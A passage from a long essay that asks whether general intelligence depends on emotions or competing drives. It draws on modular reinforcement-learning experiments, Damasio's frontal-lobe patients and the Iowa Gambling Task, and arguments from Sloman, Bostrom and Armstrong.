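The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each available action. It learned from one homeostatic reward that combined all four needs. The modular learner consisted of four such networks, which each received the same input as the single learner but a reward based on only one need. To choose a move, the program added the four networks' values for each direction and picked the direction with the highest total. The two designs had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million, so size does not explain the modular learner's better performance.

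Some invented values for two of the networks show how the adding works.

| | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food network | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Water network | 0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Total | 3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

The food network rates left highest and the water network rates right highest, but the agent goes up. This is a simple counterpart of the woman's quiet lunch with her friend, but going up was already one of the agent's four moves. If up were blocked, the agent would go right towards water, and the food network would learn about a part of the grid that the agent would have avoided if it had followed only that network's values.

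Dulberg and colleagues think conflict helps because when one need controls the movement, the networks for the other needs get to explore. A learner usually needs some random moves at first, or it may settle for the first tolerable habit it finds. The researchers started with entirely random moves and reduced the share to 1% over a period that they varied from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better the longer this period was. The modular learner's performance hardly depended on the period, and with a period of one step it did as well as the best single learners or better.

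In a second experiment, the researchers changed the agent's body halfway through training by fixing one internal level at 20, which neither learner had encountered before. The modular learner kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover. Even before the change, the single learner had overshot its set points and taken longer to settle than the modular one.

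*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the comparison to various environments, including some that changed over time. Modular agents again explored without being told to, adapted better to change, and coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. A supporting analysis attributed the last two advantages to the exploration and to more efficient internal representations. The second reason makes sense when there are many needs. If each need can be at one of ten levels, four needs have 10,000 combinations and eight have 100 million, but a network concerned with one need can learn to ignore most of these differences.

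Conflict between drives made the agents learn more about their world, and this knowledge helped them when that world changed. This result is the most direct experimental support for the breadth claim so far.

### Explanations other than separate drives

In the 2022 experiments, giving the single learner a longer period of random moves brought its performance much closer to the modular learner's. The modular design still has a practical advantage because nobody has to find the right length for that period, but this only reduces tuning and doesn't give the learner a new ability.

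The single learner's failure after the change in its body may owe something to the way Dulberg and colleagues calculated reward. Its overall drive was the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. In the modular learner, each network's drive was just the square of its own deviation. Fixing one level at 20 puts it 15 above its set point. Suppose a second need now improves from a deviation of 2 to a deviation of 1, with the other two at their set points. Its own network in the modular learner gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. The single learner gets

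√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.03

Before the change, with the other needs met, the same improvement would also have earned the single learner 3. The fixed need removes nearly all the reward for looking after the others. Thirst lowered the value of food in the same way in the earlier table, but far less. A single learner rewarded for reducing the plain sum of the squared deviations would not have this problem. It might still do worse than the modular learner, since it would also face an input it had never seen, but the comparison would be fairer.

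The benefit may also come from having several learners, regardless of what each one is for. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes programs that keep several different value functions and switch between or weight them. This helps a program adapt to new information without losing what it has already learned. In one such method, the value functions differ only because each learns from a different sample of the same experience, so they can favour different actions even though they don't serve separate needs.

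Dividing a network into modules can help even when it has only one aim. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, modular agents learned more readily than undivided ones whether to rely on their observations or their own predictions. Training the undivided agents ten times as long improved them, but they still did worse on unfamiliar versions of the task. If division alone produces much of the gain seen in agents with several drives, that gain supports modular organisation more than it supports drives.

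Four networks that all learn from the same combined reward would make a good control. If they explored and adapted as well as the four with separate needs, the benefit would come from disagreement between networks. If they did worse, the conflict between needs would have a benefit of its own.

### Needs that refill

In a more recent experiment, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether needs help a learner explore when a single network handles them all. He trained simulated agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and gave them three needs that grew over time. Seeing a new view relieved one need, picking something up relieved another, and opening or closing the door relieved the third. The program added the relief from all three to the reward for reaching the goal.

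When the needs grew slowly, all 20 training runs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone. Metoyer concludes that the needs sped up learning by giving the agent hints, since two of the three rewarded steps that led to the goal. In a control version, the needs started at the same level but did not grow back, so the agent got the hints without any recurring need. These agents first solved the task after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with about 312,000 for those with recurring needs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

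He then removed the hints and kept only the need for new views. Of 20 runs, 11 solved the task when this need grew very slowly and none did when it grew four times as fast. With a standard novelty bonus, which shrinks each time the agent sees the same view, 17 succeeded. This suggests that one well-designed incentive to seek novelty can work better than a need that builds up and subsides like hunger. It doesn't show that a learner can manage without drives, because the bonus is roughly equivalent to curiosity, which Minai counts among the drives.

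Rewarding an agent for relieving its needs can also fail, even when the agent can gain little by exploiting that reward. Over a whole attempt, the relief it can collect is limited to the level of need it started with, because each later increase in need counts against it. In Metoyer's set-up, the limit was 0.75. When he added an action that reset all the needs to zero, only 2 of 80 runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. The best available policy would have used the action once or twice and then gone on to the goal, for a total reward of at least 1.46. Most agents never learned to reach the goal and kept behaving almost at random. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action, all 20 runs of one version succeeded.

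In the same task, needs that grew quickly could produce a different failure without any such button. At one rate, 18 of 20 runs ended with the agent repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it. At a still faster rate, agents doing this kept one of their three competing needs, the need to pick things up, fairly low, while the other two stayed near their maximum. The habit did not last in a second task with a different layout, where every run succeeded.

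These results are compatible with those of Dulberg and colleagues, because Metoyer combined the agent's three needs into one reward, much as their single learner did. The results could even suggest that needs help exploration only if they are kept separate. But they are evidence against the simpler idea that giving an agent several needs will make it more capable.

### Emotions as patterns in reward

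The thesis is mainly about emotions such as anger and fear, rather than drives such as hunger and thirst. *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* (Hernández-Marcos and Ros, 2024) proposes a way for a program to learn emotions from its own experience. Its hypothesis is that each emotion corresponds to a pattern over time in things that matter to the agent, such as its recent rewards and the rewards it expects. Good results with good prospects correspond to happiness. Ordinary rewards with a sudden fall to poor prospects correspond to fear. If prospects fall only from good to average, so that the threat looks manageable, the pattern corresponds to anger. Rewards and prospects count as good or poor relative to the agent's own history, so a small reward can be a disappointment.

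They tried this on a program that had already learned to land a simulated spacecraft. A neural network trained on 20,220 sequences, each covering 20 steps of rewards and expected rewards, learned to compress each sequence into five numbers. A second program sorted the results into eight groups. The researchers matched these to seven emotions, including optimism, concern and fear, with two groups representing different strengths of optimism. About 44% of the moments fell into positive groups and 26% into negative ones, which fits a program that usually lands safely.

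The pilot could land before it had states such as fear or optimism, so finding them in its experience cannot show that they helped it learn, even though no one had to tell the program what they were. The framework allows the emotional state to feed back into the choice of action. The useful experiment would be to train pilots with and without that feedback, then test both with a new craft or on a different moon.

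The framework also derives all its emotions from one reward and the predictions based on it. If Hernández-Marcos and Ros are right about what emotions are, Silver and colleagues could accept every one of them, because a learner with a single reward could have something like fear, frustration and excitement. These would summarise how the learner was doing, rather than being separate drives competing for control. They would become competing action tendencies only if each one prepared the learner to behave differently, and grouping past experience does not do that.

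In *Persona, Ego, Shadow, and Self*, Litchiowong proposes a learner in which a small set of emotion-like variables adjusts the choice of action, with controls loosely based on Carl Jung's psychology. The planned tests move from toy problems to social tasks, then to skills that must transfer to changing conditions. Only the last stage would provide evidence about generality, particularly if it includes versions of the same learner without the emotional variables.

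### From grid worlds to human breadth

The only task the agents built by Dulberg and colleagues could do was to walk to a resource before their level of it fell too low. Adapting to an altered body is a form of flexibility, but it isn't the ability to learn a different kind of task. On Legg and Hutter's measure, it would count as better performance in a few closely related environments. As with the foraging robot, conflict led the agents to combine their existing moves in new ways but added no new moves.

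They were also short-sighted. Each step into the future halved the value of a reward, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one. Dulberg and colleagues chose this setting because the single learner did best with it. Many human goals, however, require years of effort with little reward along the way. Adding the short-term values of several drives might work well for an animal that will soon need water, but poorly for a student who has to put up with months of confusing algebra.

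Designers also gave each agent its needs, the correct level for each need, and an accurate measure of its distance from that level. A person who wants to be a good friend has no such measure, and she may revise her idea of what a good friend is. She also gains new aims as she learns, while a programmer has to add each new need to a modular learner by hand. Gros's argument about unforeseen options applies to both designs, since neither agent could discover that something outside its list of needs was worth having.

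Dulberg and colleagues expect the advantages of separate drives to grow in richer worlds with more needs. That is plausible, because there would be more situations to learn about and more conflicts. But decisions would also become harder. Adding up the values worked well with four needs, but with forty, many weak preferences for staying put could outweigh one urgent reason to leave. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a further learner might adjust how much weight each need gets. That learner would need a standard for judging its decisions, and if the standard is how well the agent does overall, the agent again relies on a single measure of success, at a higher level.

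A stronger test would train several designs on many different tasks with the same computing power and measure how quickly each learned new kinds of task. The designs would include separate drives, a single combined reward, a single reward with a novelty bonus, and several networks that share the same reward. Much larger AI systems, trained in other ways, provide some evidence about how far a learner can get without bodily needs.

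Even if separate drives clearly outperformed a single reward, that would leave open whether human minds work this way. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* applies modular reinforcement learning to everyday human behaviour and estimates the hidden rewards from what people do. One reason for using modules is that the calculations for a single learner become unmanageable in natural surroundings. Modules therefore make the scientist's work easier, and they may also help a brain with limited resources. But a model that adds up separate values and one that starts from a single combined value can often predict the same movement, so researchers would need cases where the two predict different choices to tell them apart.

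## What brain damage shows about emotion and intelligence

Brain damage sometimes impairs a person's emotions but leaves language, memory and reasoning intact. If human intelligence depends on emotion, people with such damage should get worse at many kinds of task. The best-known patients do well on almost every psychological test, but they can no longer manage their own lives.

### Elliot and patient EVR

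In *A Modern Phineas Gage* (1994), a chapter of his book *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a man he calls Elliot. Elliot was in his thirties, with a family and a good job, when he developed a benign brain tumour the size of a small orange. Surgeons removed it along with damaged tissue from both frontal lobes. The damage was worst in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

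Elliot could talk, move and remember as well as before, but he could not keep a job. When given documents to sort, he fully understood them but would spend an afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date or size, or stop to read one for the rest of the day. His employer dismissed him, and so did later ones. He ignored his friends' warnings and lost all his savings in a business venture with a disreputable partner. He divorced, married a woman his family disliked, and divorced again.

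Elliot's IQ was in the superior range, and he passed tests designed to detect frontal damage. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by a rule that the examiner changes without warning. Many patients with frontal damage keep using the old rule, but Elliot switched easily. He could also make sensible estimates from limited knowledge, such as the number of giraffes in New York City.

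Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver tested whether Elliot still understood other people by giving him a series of social problems. In one, somebody has broken a spouse's flower pot and wants to prevent a row. Elliot suggested as many relevant solutions as the comparison group, thought about consequences more than they did, and reasoned about moral dilemmas at an advanced level. But at the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

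Paul Eslinger and Damasio had described a patient called EVR in 1985 who is almost certainly Elliot, so the two cases should be counted as one piece of evidence. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes EVR as a responsible man who had a tumour removed at 35, then lost his work, went bankrupt and made a short-lived second marriage. Damasio's notes cite a 1991 paper by Saver and himself for Elliot's social tests, and *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) lists both that paper and Damasio's book among the reports on EVR.

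According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, EVR had been a successful accountant, and choosing a restaurant could now take him two hours or more. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes the original report's description of how he would go through each restaurant's seating plan and menu.

Damasio at first paid little attention to Elliot's emotions. After many hours of conversation, he realised that he had never seen Elliot sad, impatient or frustrated, and that he was more upset by Elliot's story than Elliot was. Elliot then told the researchers that subjects that used to move him no longer did. This suggested that his flat emotions might explain his bad decisions.

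If so, the case supports only part of the thesis. Elliot had plenty of options, even for calming an angry spouse, but he had lost the ability to choose among them and act on the choice.

### Somatic markers

Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When an action turns out well or badly, the person's body reacts, and the ventromedial cortex helps link that reaction to the kind of situation that produced it. When she later considers a similar action, the ventromedial cortex reactivates the bodily state, or part of it. The state marks the option as good or bad, so she can reject some options at once and reason about the rest. Suppose the friend whom the woman shouted at, and felt guilty about, lets her down again. She thinks of ringing him to shout, her stomach tightens, and she considers something else.

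A marker can work without a person noticing it, or it can be a feeling that the person takes into account. Damasio proposed that the body need not react every time, because the brain can sometimes produce the pattern it would have received if the body had reacted. He called this an "as-if" loop.

Damasio suspected that without markers Elliot saw a "hopelessly flat" landscape of options. That would explain why he struggled to choose a restaurant. There is always one more fact about a menu to consider, and none of the facts made him want to stop. Emotion could have ended his deliberation, but so could Simon's rule of settling for something good enough. Elliot was clever enough to understand such a rule, so a full explanation must also account for why he didn't use one.

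By 1994 Damasio's team had studied twelve patients with similar damage, all of whom made bad decisions and had flat emotions. This doesn't show that flat emotion caused the bad decisions, because the same brain area could serve both emotion and some other process that decisions need. Schneider and Koenigs report that people with ventromedial damage also have trouble imagining future events and invented scenes, which may make them plan badly whatever they feel.

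### The Iowa Gambling Task

To test the hypothesis, researchers first needed a task that patients like Elliot would fail. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced one, later called the Iowa Gambling Task.

A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks, one card at a time. The player wins some money with every card, and some cards also carry a loss. The game lasts 100 cards, though the player does not know this. The decks pay as follows.

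| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who draws equally from all four decks breaks even, while one who draws only from A and B loses $2,500, more than the loan. But A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much per card and their losses take a while to appear.

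Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage, including EVR, continued to prefer A and B.

The patients might have been unusually attracted to rewards, unusually indifferent to punishments, or indifferent to the future. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes a modified game that helps separate these explanations. The punishments come immediately and the rewards come later, and a player does best by accepting bigger immediate losses for bigger gains. If the patients had craved rewards or not minded punishments, they should have done well. They again chose the decks that were worse in the long run, which fits indifference to the future.

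In 1997 the team measured how much people sweated as they played. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what the player thought was going on. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) tested the idea, described in its abstract, that an unconscious bias comes before conscious reasoning and helps it. The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997) reports the main results. After a few losses, healthy players began to sweat before drawing from the bad decks, and they avoided those decks before they could say why. By about card 50 they all had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. By card 80, seven of the ten could explain how to win, and the other three still chose well.

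The patients did not sweat in anticipation. India Environment Portal's *The best guide* reports that three of them worked out which decks were good and which were bad but still chose badly. Elliot had also failed to act on what he knew.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players had chosen well before they knew which decks were better. The original study had asked broad questions about the game and how players felt about it, which people may answer vaguely even when they know more. Maia and McClelland instead asked detailed questions about each deck, such as how much a player expected to win or lose from it on average. When players were choosing well, their answers nearly always showed enough knowledge to explain their choices. Players could identify the better decks more reliably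 than they drew from them.

If players already know that deck A is risky, they may sweat because they know it, and the sweating may not guide their choice. The experiment therefore does not show that bodily signals come before knowledge of the risk.

Bechara and Damasio's group replied in 2005 that the hypothesis had never required the markers to be unconscious. They also pointed to the patients who understood the game and still lost, as evidence that knowledge is not enough. This is a good reply about the patients, but with it the group gave up their most striking claim about healthy people.

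Another, simpler explanation of the patients' losses is that they had trouble unlearning an early preference. Players first learn that A and B pay more, and to win they have to drop that preference when the big losses arrive. Schneider and Koenigs describe several studies in which people with ventromedial damage were slow to change their choices after rewards changed. The modified game does not rule this out, because its worse decks also look better at first. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses in A and B came at the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then chose about as well as healthy people.

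A person who cannot abandon a choice that has gone bad would still struggle badly in real life. But that is a problem with updating what they have learned, which might or might not be emotional. People with damage higher up on the outer side of the frontal lobes can also do badly on the task, apparently because they have trouble planning and keeping track. So we can't tell from a low score what has gone wrong.

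The role of the body is even less certain. Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that nobody had shown that feedback from the body causes good decisions. The most direct test comes from people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. Their bodies hardly react to emotional events. In a 2004 study led by Heather Heims, Hugo Critchley's group found that these people did no worse than healthy people on the gambling task.

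Damasio's supporters can answer that the as-if loop can produce the markers when the body does not. These patients also fell ill as adults, after their brains had had decades to learn what a pounding heart means. The answer may be right, but it changes the hypothesis a great deal. If a marker can work without any change in the body, it is an internal signal that an option is good or bad, and an engineer could build such a signal without building a body.

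### When weaker emotion pays

In 2005 Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein and colleagues, including Bechara and Damasio, gave people a game in which fear of losing cost them money. Each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round she could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. If she lost the toss, the dollar was gone, and if she won, she got $2.50. A bet was worth $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for not betting. A player who bet every time would finish with $25 on average, and had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

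In a betting game, patients with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion bet in more than four rounds out of five and ended up with more money than healthy people. The healthy people bet in fewer than three rounds out of five and became more cautious after a loss.

A person who is not put off by losses does well when the risks are worth taking and badly when they are not, which could explain both this result and the gambling task. So emotion helps or hurts depending on the environment, and any general benefit would have to come from the mixture of situations that people actually meet. Fear of losing a dollar reduces earnings in a game with a known and generous payoff, but it may protect against larger losses in business dealings with a stranger.

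Schneider and Koenigs describe gambling experiments in which patients with ventromedial damage were more inclined than healthy people to take a sure gain over a risky one, but also more inclined to gamble when the alternative was a sure loss. A general liking for risk would not explain both choices. They may have chosen this way because they reacted to the sure amount in front of them and felt little about the outcomes they had to imagine. If so, the specific thing emotion supplies is a present reaction to an event that has not happened.

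The patients' preferences may also be less irrational than they look. Earlier studies found that people with this damage sometimes chose X over Y, Y over Z and then Z over X. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) had people choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more from one occasion to the next, but were consistent with a stable underlying ranking.

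Variable choices can look irrational even when the preferences behind them are consistent. Suppose two people both rank X above Y above Z, but one follows her ranking in 95% of choices and the other in 75%. If each makes the three possible comparisons once, the first person's choices will form a circle, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, about 5% of the time, and the second person's about 19% of the time. Damage of this kind might therefore make values noisier without removing them. A noisy ranking would do little harm to a choice between two chocolate bars, but more to a plan that requires a hundred decisions.

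### Where intelligence tests find damage

Researchers have also started from low test scores and asked where the damage lies. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) used the scores of 241 patients on many tests to estimate g, the general factor. Low g was associated with damage to a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the connections between them. The parietal lobes lie towards the top and back of the brain.

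Similar regions are linked to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on what one has learned. Among 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the cortex, the extent of damage to certain frontal and parietal regions predicted how much fluid intelligence they had lost, while damage elsewhere did not. Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified* describes a later analysis that places the critical regions mainly in the right frontal lobe, with only a weak contribution from the parietal lobe.

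Whichever map is right, the areas that matter most for test scores are largely different from the area damaged in patients like Elliot. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 patients in which poor performance on the gambling task was linked mostly to ventromedial damage, while trouble with planning and mental control was linked to damage to the upper outer frontal lobes and the anterior cingulate cortex. This is strong evidence that people can lose much of what the ventromedial cortex does and keep their general intelligence, as tests measure it.

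Elliot's IQ test may have missed a real loss, because standard IQ tests give a lot of credit for vocabulary and other things a person learned long ago. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* reports the argument that frontal patients kept normal IQs because the tests of the time hardly measured fluid intelligence. It also cites another research group that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a reasoning test with visual patterns, so the matter is unsettled.

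The objection is weak in Elliot's case. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes research which found that loss of fluid intelligence entirely accounted for difficulties with the card-sorting test in patients with frontal damage, Parkinson's disease or a form of dementia. Elliot had no difficulty with the test, so he had probably kept his fluid intelligence as well.

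The same research found some tests on which fluid intelligence does not explain patients' performance. The clearest examples are tests of multitasking, where a person must keep a main goal in mind while dealing with several smaller ones. Elliot had very similar trouble with the documents. In one test, people go round a shopping centre with a list of errands and some rules. Three patients with frontal lobe damage worked inefficiently and broke the rules, and a later study linked these failures specifically to ventromedial damage.

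These results support Claudius Gros's idea that emotions help people allocate their time. Patients with frontal lobe damage can solve puzzles, which come with a goal and a stopping point, yet fail at a morning of errands, where they have to decide what to do next and when to give up on it. It is harder to say whether emotion explains the difference, because errands also require people to remember what they planned to do and notice the right moment to do it.

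### Damage before the mind has developed

Elliot grew up with normal emotions and learned to read, work and deal with people before he fell ill, so we can't learn from his case whether a child needs emotions to become intelligent.

Two young adults provide better evidence on that question because both had damage to the prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. One, a woman of 20, was run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a man in his twenties, had a tumour removed at three months. Both recovered well and grew up in stable homes. As adults they had normal basic intellectual abilities, but they lied, stole, kept no friends or jobs and made no plans. They failed the gambling task much as Elliot's group had.

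Unlike Elliot, who still knew the social and moral rules he neglected, they had apparently never learned these rules. They reasoned about moral dilemmas like young children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

So emotional learning may be necessary for some kinds of knowledge but not others. A child who feels little when someone scolds her, or when a friend cries, misses lessons about people that other children learn every day. These two patients still seem to have learned to speak and to solve ordinary test problems. But they were only two people, and their damage spared much of the affective system. Their cases show that test intelligence can develop normally without one part of that system, but not whether it can do so without the rest.

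People born unable to feel pain show a similar but simpler pattern. According to Damasio, they do not learn to behave normally. They bend their joints until the ligaments tear, and they fail to pull away from a hot plate. Their ability to feel pleasure doesn't make up for the missing pain. So people learn particular things from particular kinds of feeling. This gives some support to the claim that a wide range of feelings produces a wide range of abilities, although learning to avoid burns is very different from learning algebra.

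### Losing the urge to act

In akinetic mutism, people are awake and not paralysed, but they hardly speak or move of their own accord. It usually follows damage to the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides of the brain. One woman who recovered after a stroke said she had not talked because she really had nothing to say.

A person in this state has almost no range of behaviour, whatever she might be capable of. This is the best clinical evidence that people need some kind of push to use their intelligence, and it supports Minai's point that passive systems differ from animals. It doesn't show that the pushes have to compete. These patients also barely respond to questions, so their ability to reason is hard to test.

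Some patients lose most of their interests but keep a few. *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, by Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, describes PG, a woman with severe brain damage from an infection. She swung between impulsiveness and apathy. She had an increased urge to eat, and eating and playing games were the only activities she started without prompting.

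Her case is close to what the thesis predicts, which is that a person with fewer drives takes up fewer activities and so, over the years, practises and learns fewer things. But the damage also extended into her temporal lobes and made her inattentive, so her narrow life may have had several causes.

### Sutskever's comparison with a value function

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, described a very similar patient in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to decide which socks to wear and made terrible financial decisions.

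Sutskever did not name the patient. If he meant Elliot, his account differs from the published one in some details. Elliot had a tumour, the published story is about restaurants, and Damasio mentions rare, brief outbursts of anger, so Elliot's emotions had not gone completely.

Patel asked what emotion corresponds to in machine learning, and Sutskever suggested "some kind of a value function thing". He thought that people have a very robust sense of how well they are doing, which evolution has tied to their emotions, and that this sense helps a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours. He also suggested that emotions are useful in many situations because they are simple.

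The comparison fits Elliot fairly well. In the card-sorting test, the examiner says after every card whether the choice was right, so the person hardly needs to estimate what lies ahead. The result of a business deal may come years later. But Elliot had lost something narrower than a general value function. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study in which people with ventromedial damage struggled to learn which decks of cards paid better but had no trouble learning which of two hand movements did.

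Sutskever's remarks support the thesis less than they seem to. A value function is a single running estimate, so it doesn't require competing emotions. He also said later in the interview that a learner without a value function can do everything that a learner with one can, only more slowly. If that is also true of emotions, they aren't necessary for any particular ability. They could still matter a great deal under François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which rates a learner as more intelligent the less experience it needs.

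### Test scores, practical life and the emotions that remain

Whether intelligence survives ventromedial damage depends on the measure. People with this damage do about as well on ordinary intelligence tests as they did before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this part of the affective system supports general reasoning. But they become much worse at keeping a job, a marriage and some savings. If choosing goals is part of intelligence, then Elliot lost a large part of his intelligence.

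It is less clear whether such damage narrows the range of actions people can think of. Elliot produced as many solutions to social problems as other people did. In a larger 2017 study, which Schneider and Koenigs review, patients considered open-ended predicaments, such as an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they could not pay, and came up with fewer valid options than the comparison groups. This looks like the narrowing that the thesis predicts, but poor imagination would also explain why the patients had trouble with the unpaid bill as well as the angry friend.

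The patients' emotional losses are also smaller and less uniform than the phrase "a man without emotion" implies. In early studies, people with ventromedial damage sweated less than others when they saw disturbing pictures, and some reported weaker negative feelings. A 2011 study found that they reacted normally when researchers put them into different moods, and that they generally had more negative feelings than other people. Irritability is one of the most common results of the damage. Findings on regret also conflict, perhaps because the patients who felt less of it also had damage farther out to the side. Bechara and Damasio have proposed that people with ventromedial damage still react to losing money and have lost only the reaction to the prospect of losing it.

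Frontal lobe surgery can also relieve a person's suffering without removing the pain itself or the ability to feel cheerful. As a trainee, Damasio saw a man with excruciating facial pain two days after such an operation. The man was playing cards and said cheerfully that the pains were the same but he felt fine.

Nearly everyone in these studies therefore has some working emotions, because many parts of the brain produce affect, from the brainstem to the cortex. In 1975, an infection destroyed one man's insula on both sides, along with much of the surrounding tissue that deals with emotion. He still felt pain and pleasure and showed ordinary emotions, but he became severely amnesic because the infection had also destroyed his hippocampus. Damage that removed every source of affect would almost certainly also destroy memory or wakefulness, and doctors could then learn very little from the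 patient about whether intelligence needs emotion.

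## Whether something other than emotion could do the same work

We therefore cannot learn from medical cases whether another mechanism could replace emotion. If emotions support intelligence because of what they do, such as interrupting us in an emergency or making us explore, then anything else that did these things equally well should support as much intelligence. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a substitute is possible and whether it would itself be an emotion, and much of the argument is about the second question.

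### Motives, alarms and limited attention

In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) argues that the claim that intelligence requires emotions is either trivial or false, depending on what "emotion" means. If the word covers every goal and preference, the claim is true but trivial, because any agent needs goals to act and preferences to choose. If it means states in which one part of a mind disrupts another, as when someone is too frightened to think, he says the claim is false. Such states can get in the way of sensible decisions.

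Something can be disruptive and still be necessary. Friction slows a cyclist down, but nobody could ride without it. So Sloman also needs to explain how an intelligent agent could come to have disruptive states that it doesn't need.

His explanation builds on Simon's interrupts. A robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs what Sloman calls an alarm. It matches signals from many parts of the system against simple patterns and can redirect the whole system very quickly. Because it has to be fast, it is also rather stupid, so its benefits come with disruptions. The alarm a woman needs to make her drop her report when she smells smoke may also make her jump up for burnt toast, or pull her thoughts back to a friend who has let her down.

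Sloman's earlier paper with Monica Croucher, *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), describes emotions as arising when the fulfilment or violation of one motive disturbs processes that other motives have started. Many readers took the paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions. Sloman replies that it claimed only that the mechanisms intelligence requires would make emotional states possible. Emotions could be a side effect of those mechanisms without being necessary for intelligence. Sloman thinks Antonio Damasio makes the same mistake in inferring from patients with frontal damage that intelligence requires emotion, since the damage could have destroyed a mechanism that both rely on.

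The two papers are therefore consistent, and together they separate two claims about necessity. One is that a general mind cannot avoid having a capacity for emotion. The other, which the thesis makes, is that emotion is the reason the mind is general. If Sloman is right about alarms, every general mind we could actually build may be capable of emotional states, but these states would be a by-product, like the waste heat of a petrol engine, and not the reason for its generality.

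However, an alarm's function is hard to separate from its side effects. An alarm that never disturbed anything would be useless, and when smoke makes the woman drop her report, that disturbance is the alarm's purpose. Sloman's argument works best for disruptions that continue after a person has dealt with the problem, or that concern something she knows is unimportant.

In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) sorts emotions by the parts of a mind they require. Startle needs only old mechanisms that people share with many other animals. Feeling apprehensive about a risky plan requires an ability to plan. Feeling humiliated because a famous person has pointed out one's silly mistake in a public lecture requires some idea of how one looks to others, which a newborn baby may be incapable of having. On this account, new mental abilities make new emotions possible, which fits the suggestion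 that intelligence came first in the pattern Gros saw across species.

In a simple reactive system, conflicting patterns of activity compete and the strongest one wins. A deliberative system builds plans of several steps and compares them before it acts. Sloman points out that evolution or training can give a reactive system the same behaviours as a deliberative one, but the reactive system then has to store far more special cases. Ten basic actions make 100,000 five-step plans, and a planner can assemble whichever one it needs. If the breadth of human intelligence comes mostly from planning, then competition between ready-made action tendencies contributes little to it. The planner still needs motives, or it would have no grounds for preferring one plan to another.

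### Goals and the machinery that serves them

A general mind may need motives, but Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it does not need particular ones, such as a wish for company or a fear of injury. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

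He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also avoids relying on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, since his claim would still hold if, for example, a strong enough desire could outweigh any motives that come with knowledge.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, provided that the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that has no anger or affection. By Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, it pursues whatever reward it is given about as well as any agent could.

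So emotions are not necessary for generality if computing power is unlimited. But nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines a similar super-agent designing an agent that could exist in our world and would serve a given goal. Since the super-agent would be good at this whatever the goal was, he concludes that efficient real-world agents with almost any goal are possible.

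The thought experiment does not specify what the designer would put inside the smaller agent. The agent would have to use computing sparingly, and it might well include alarms, or quick reactions that resemble fear. Armstrong does not need to settle this, because he judges an agent by whether it achieves its goals in varied situations, not by its inner workings.

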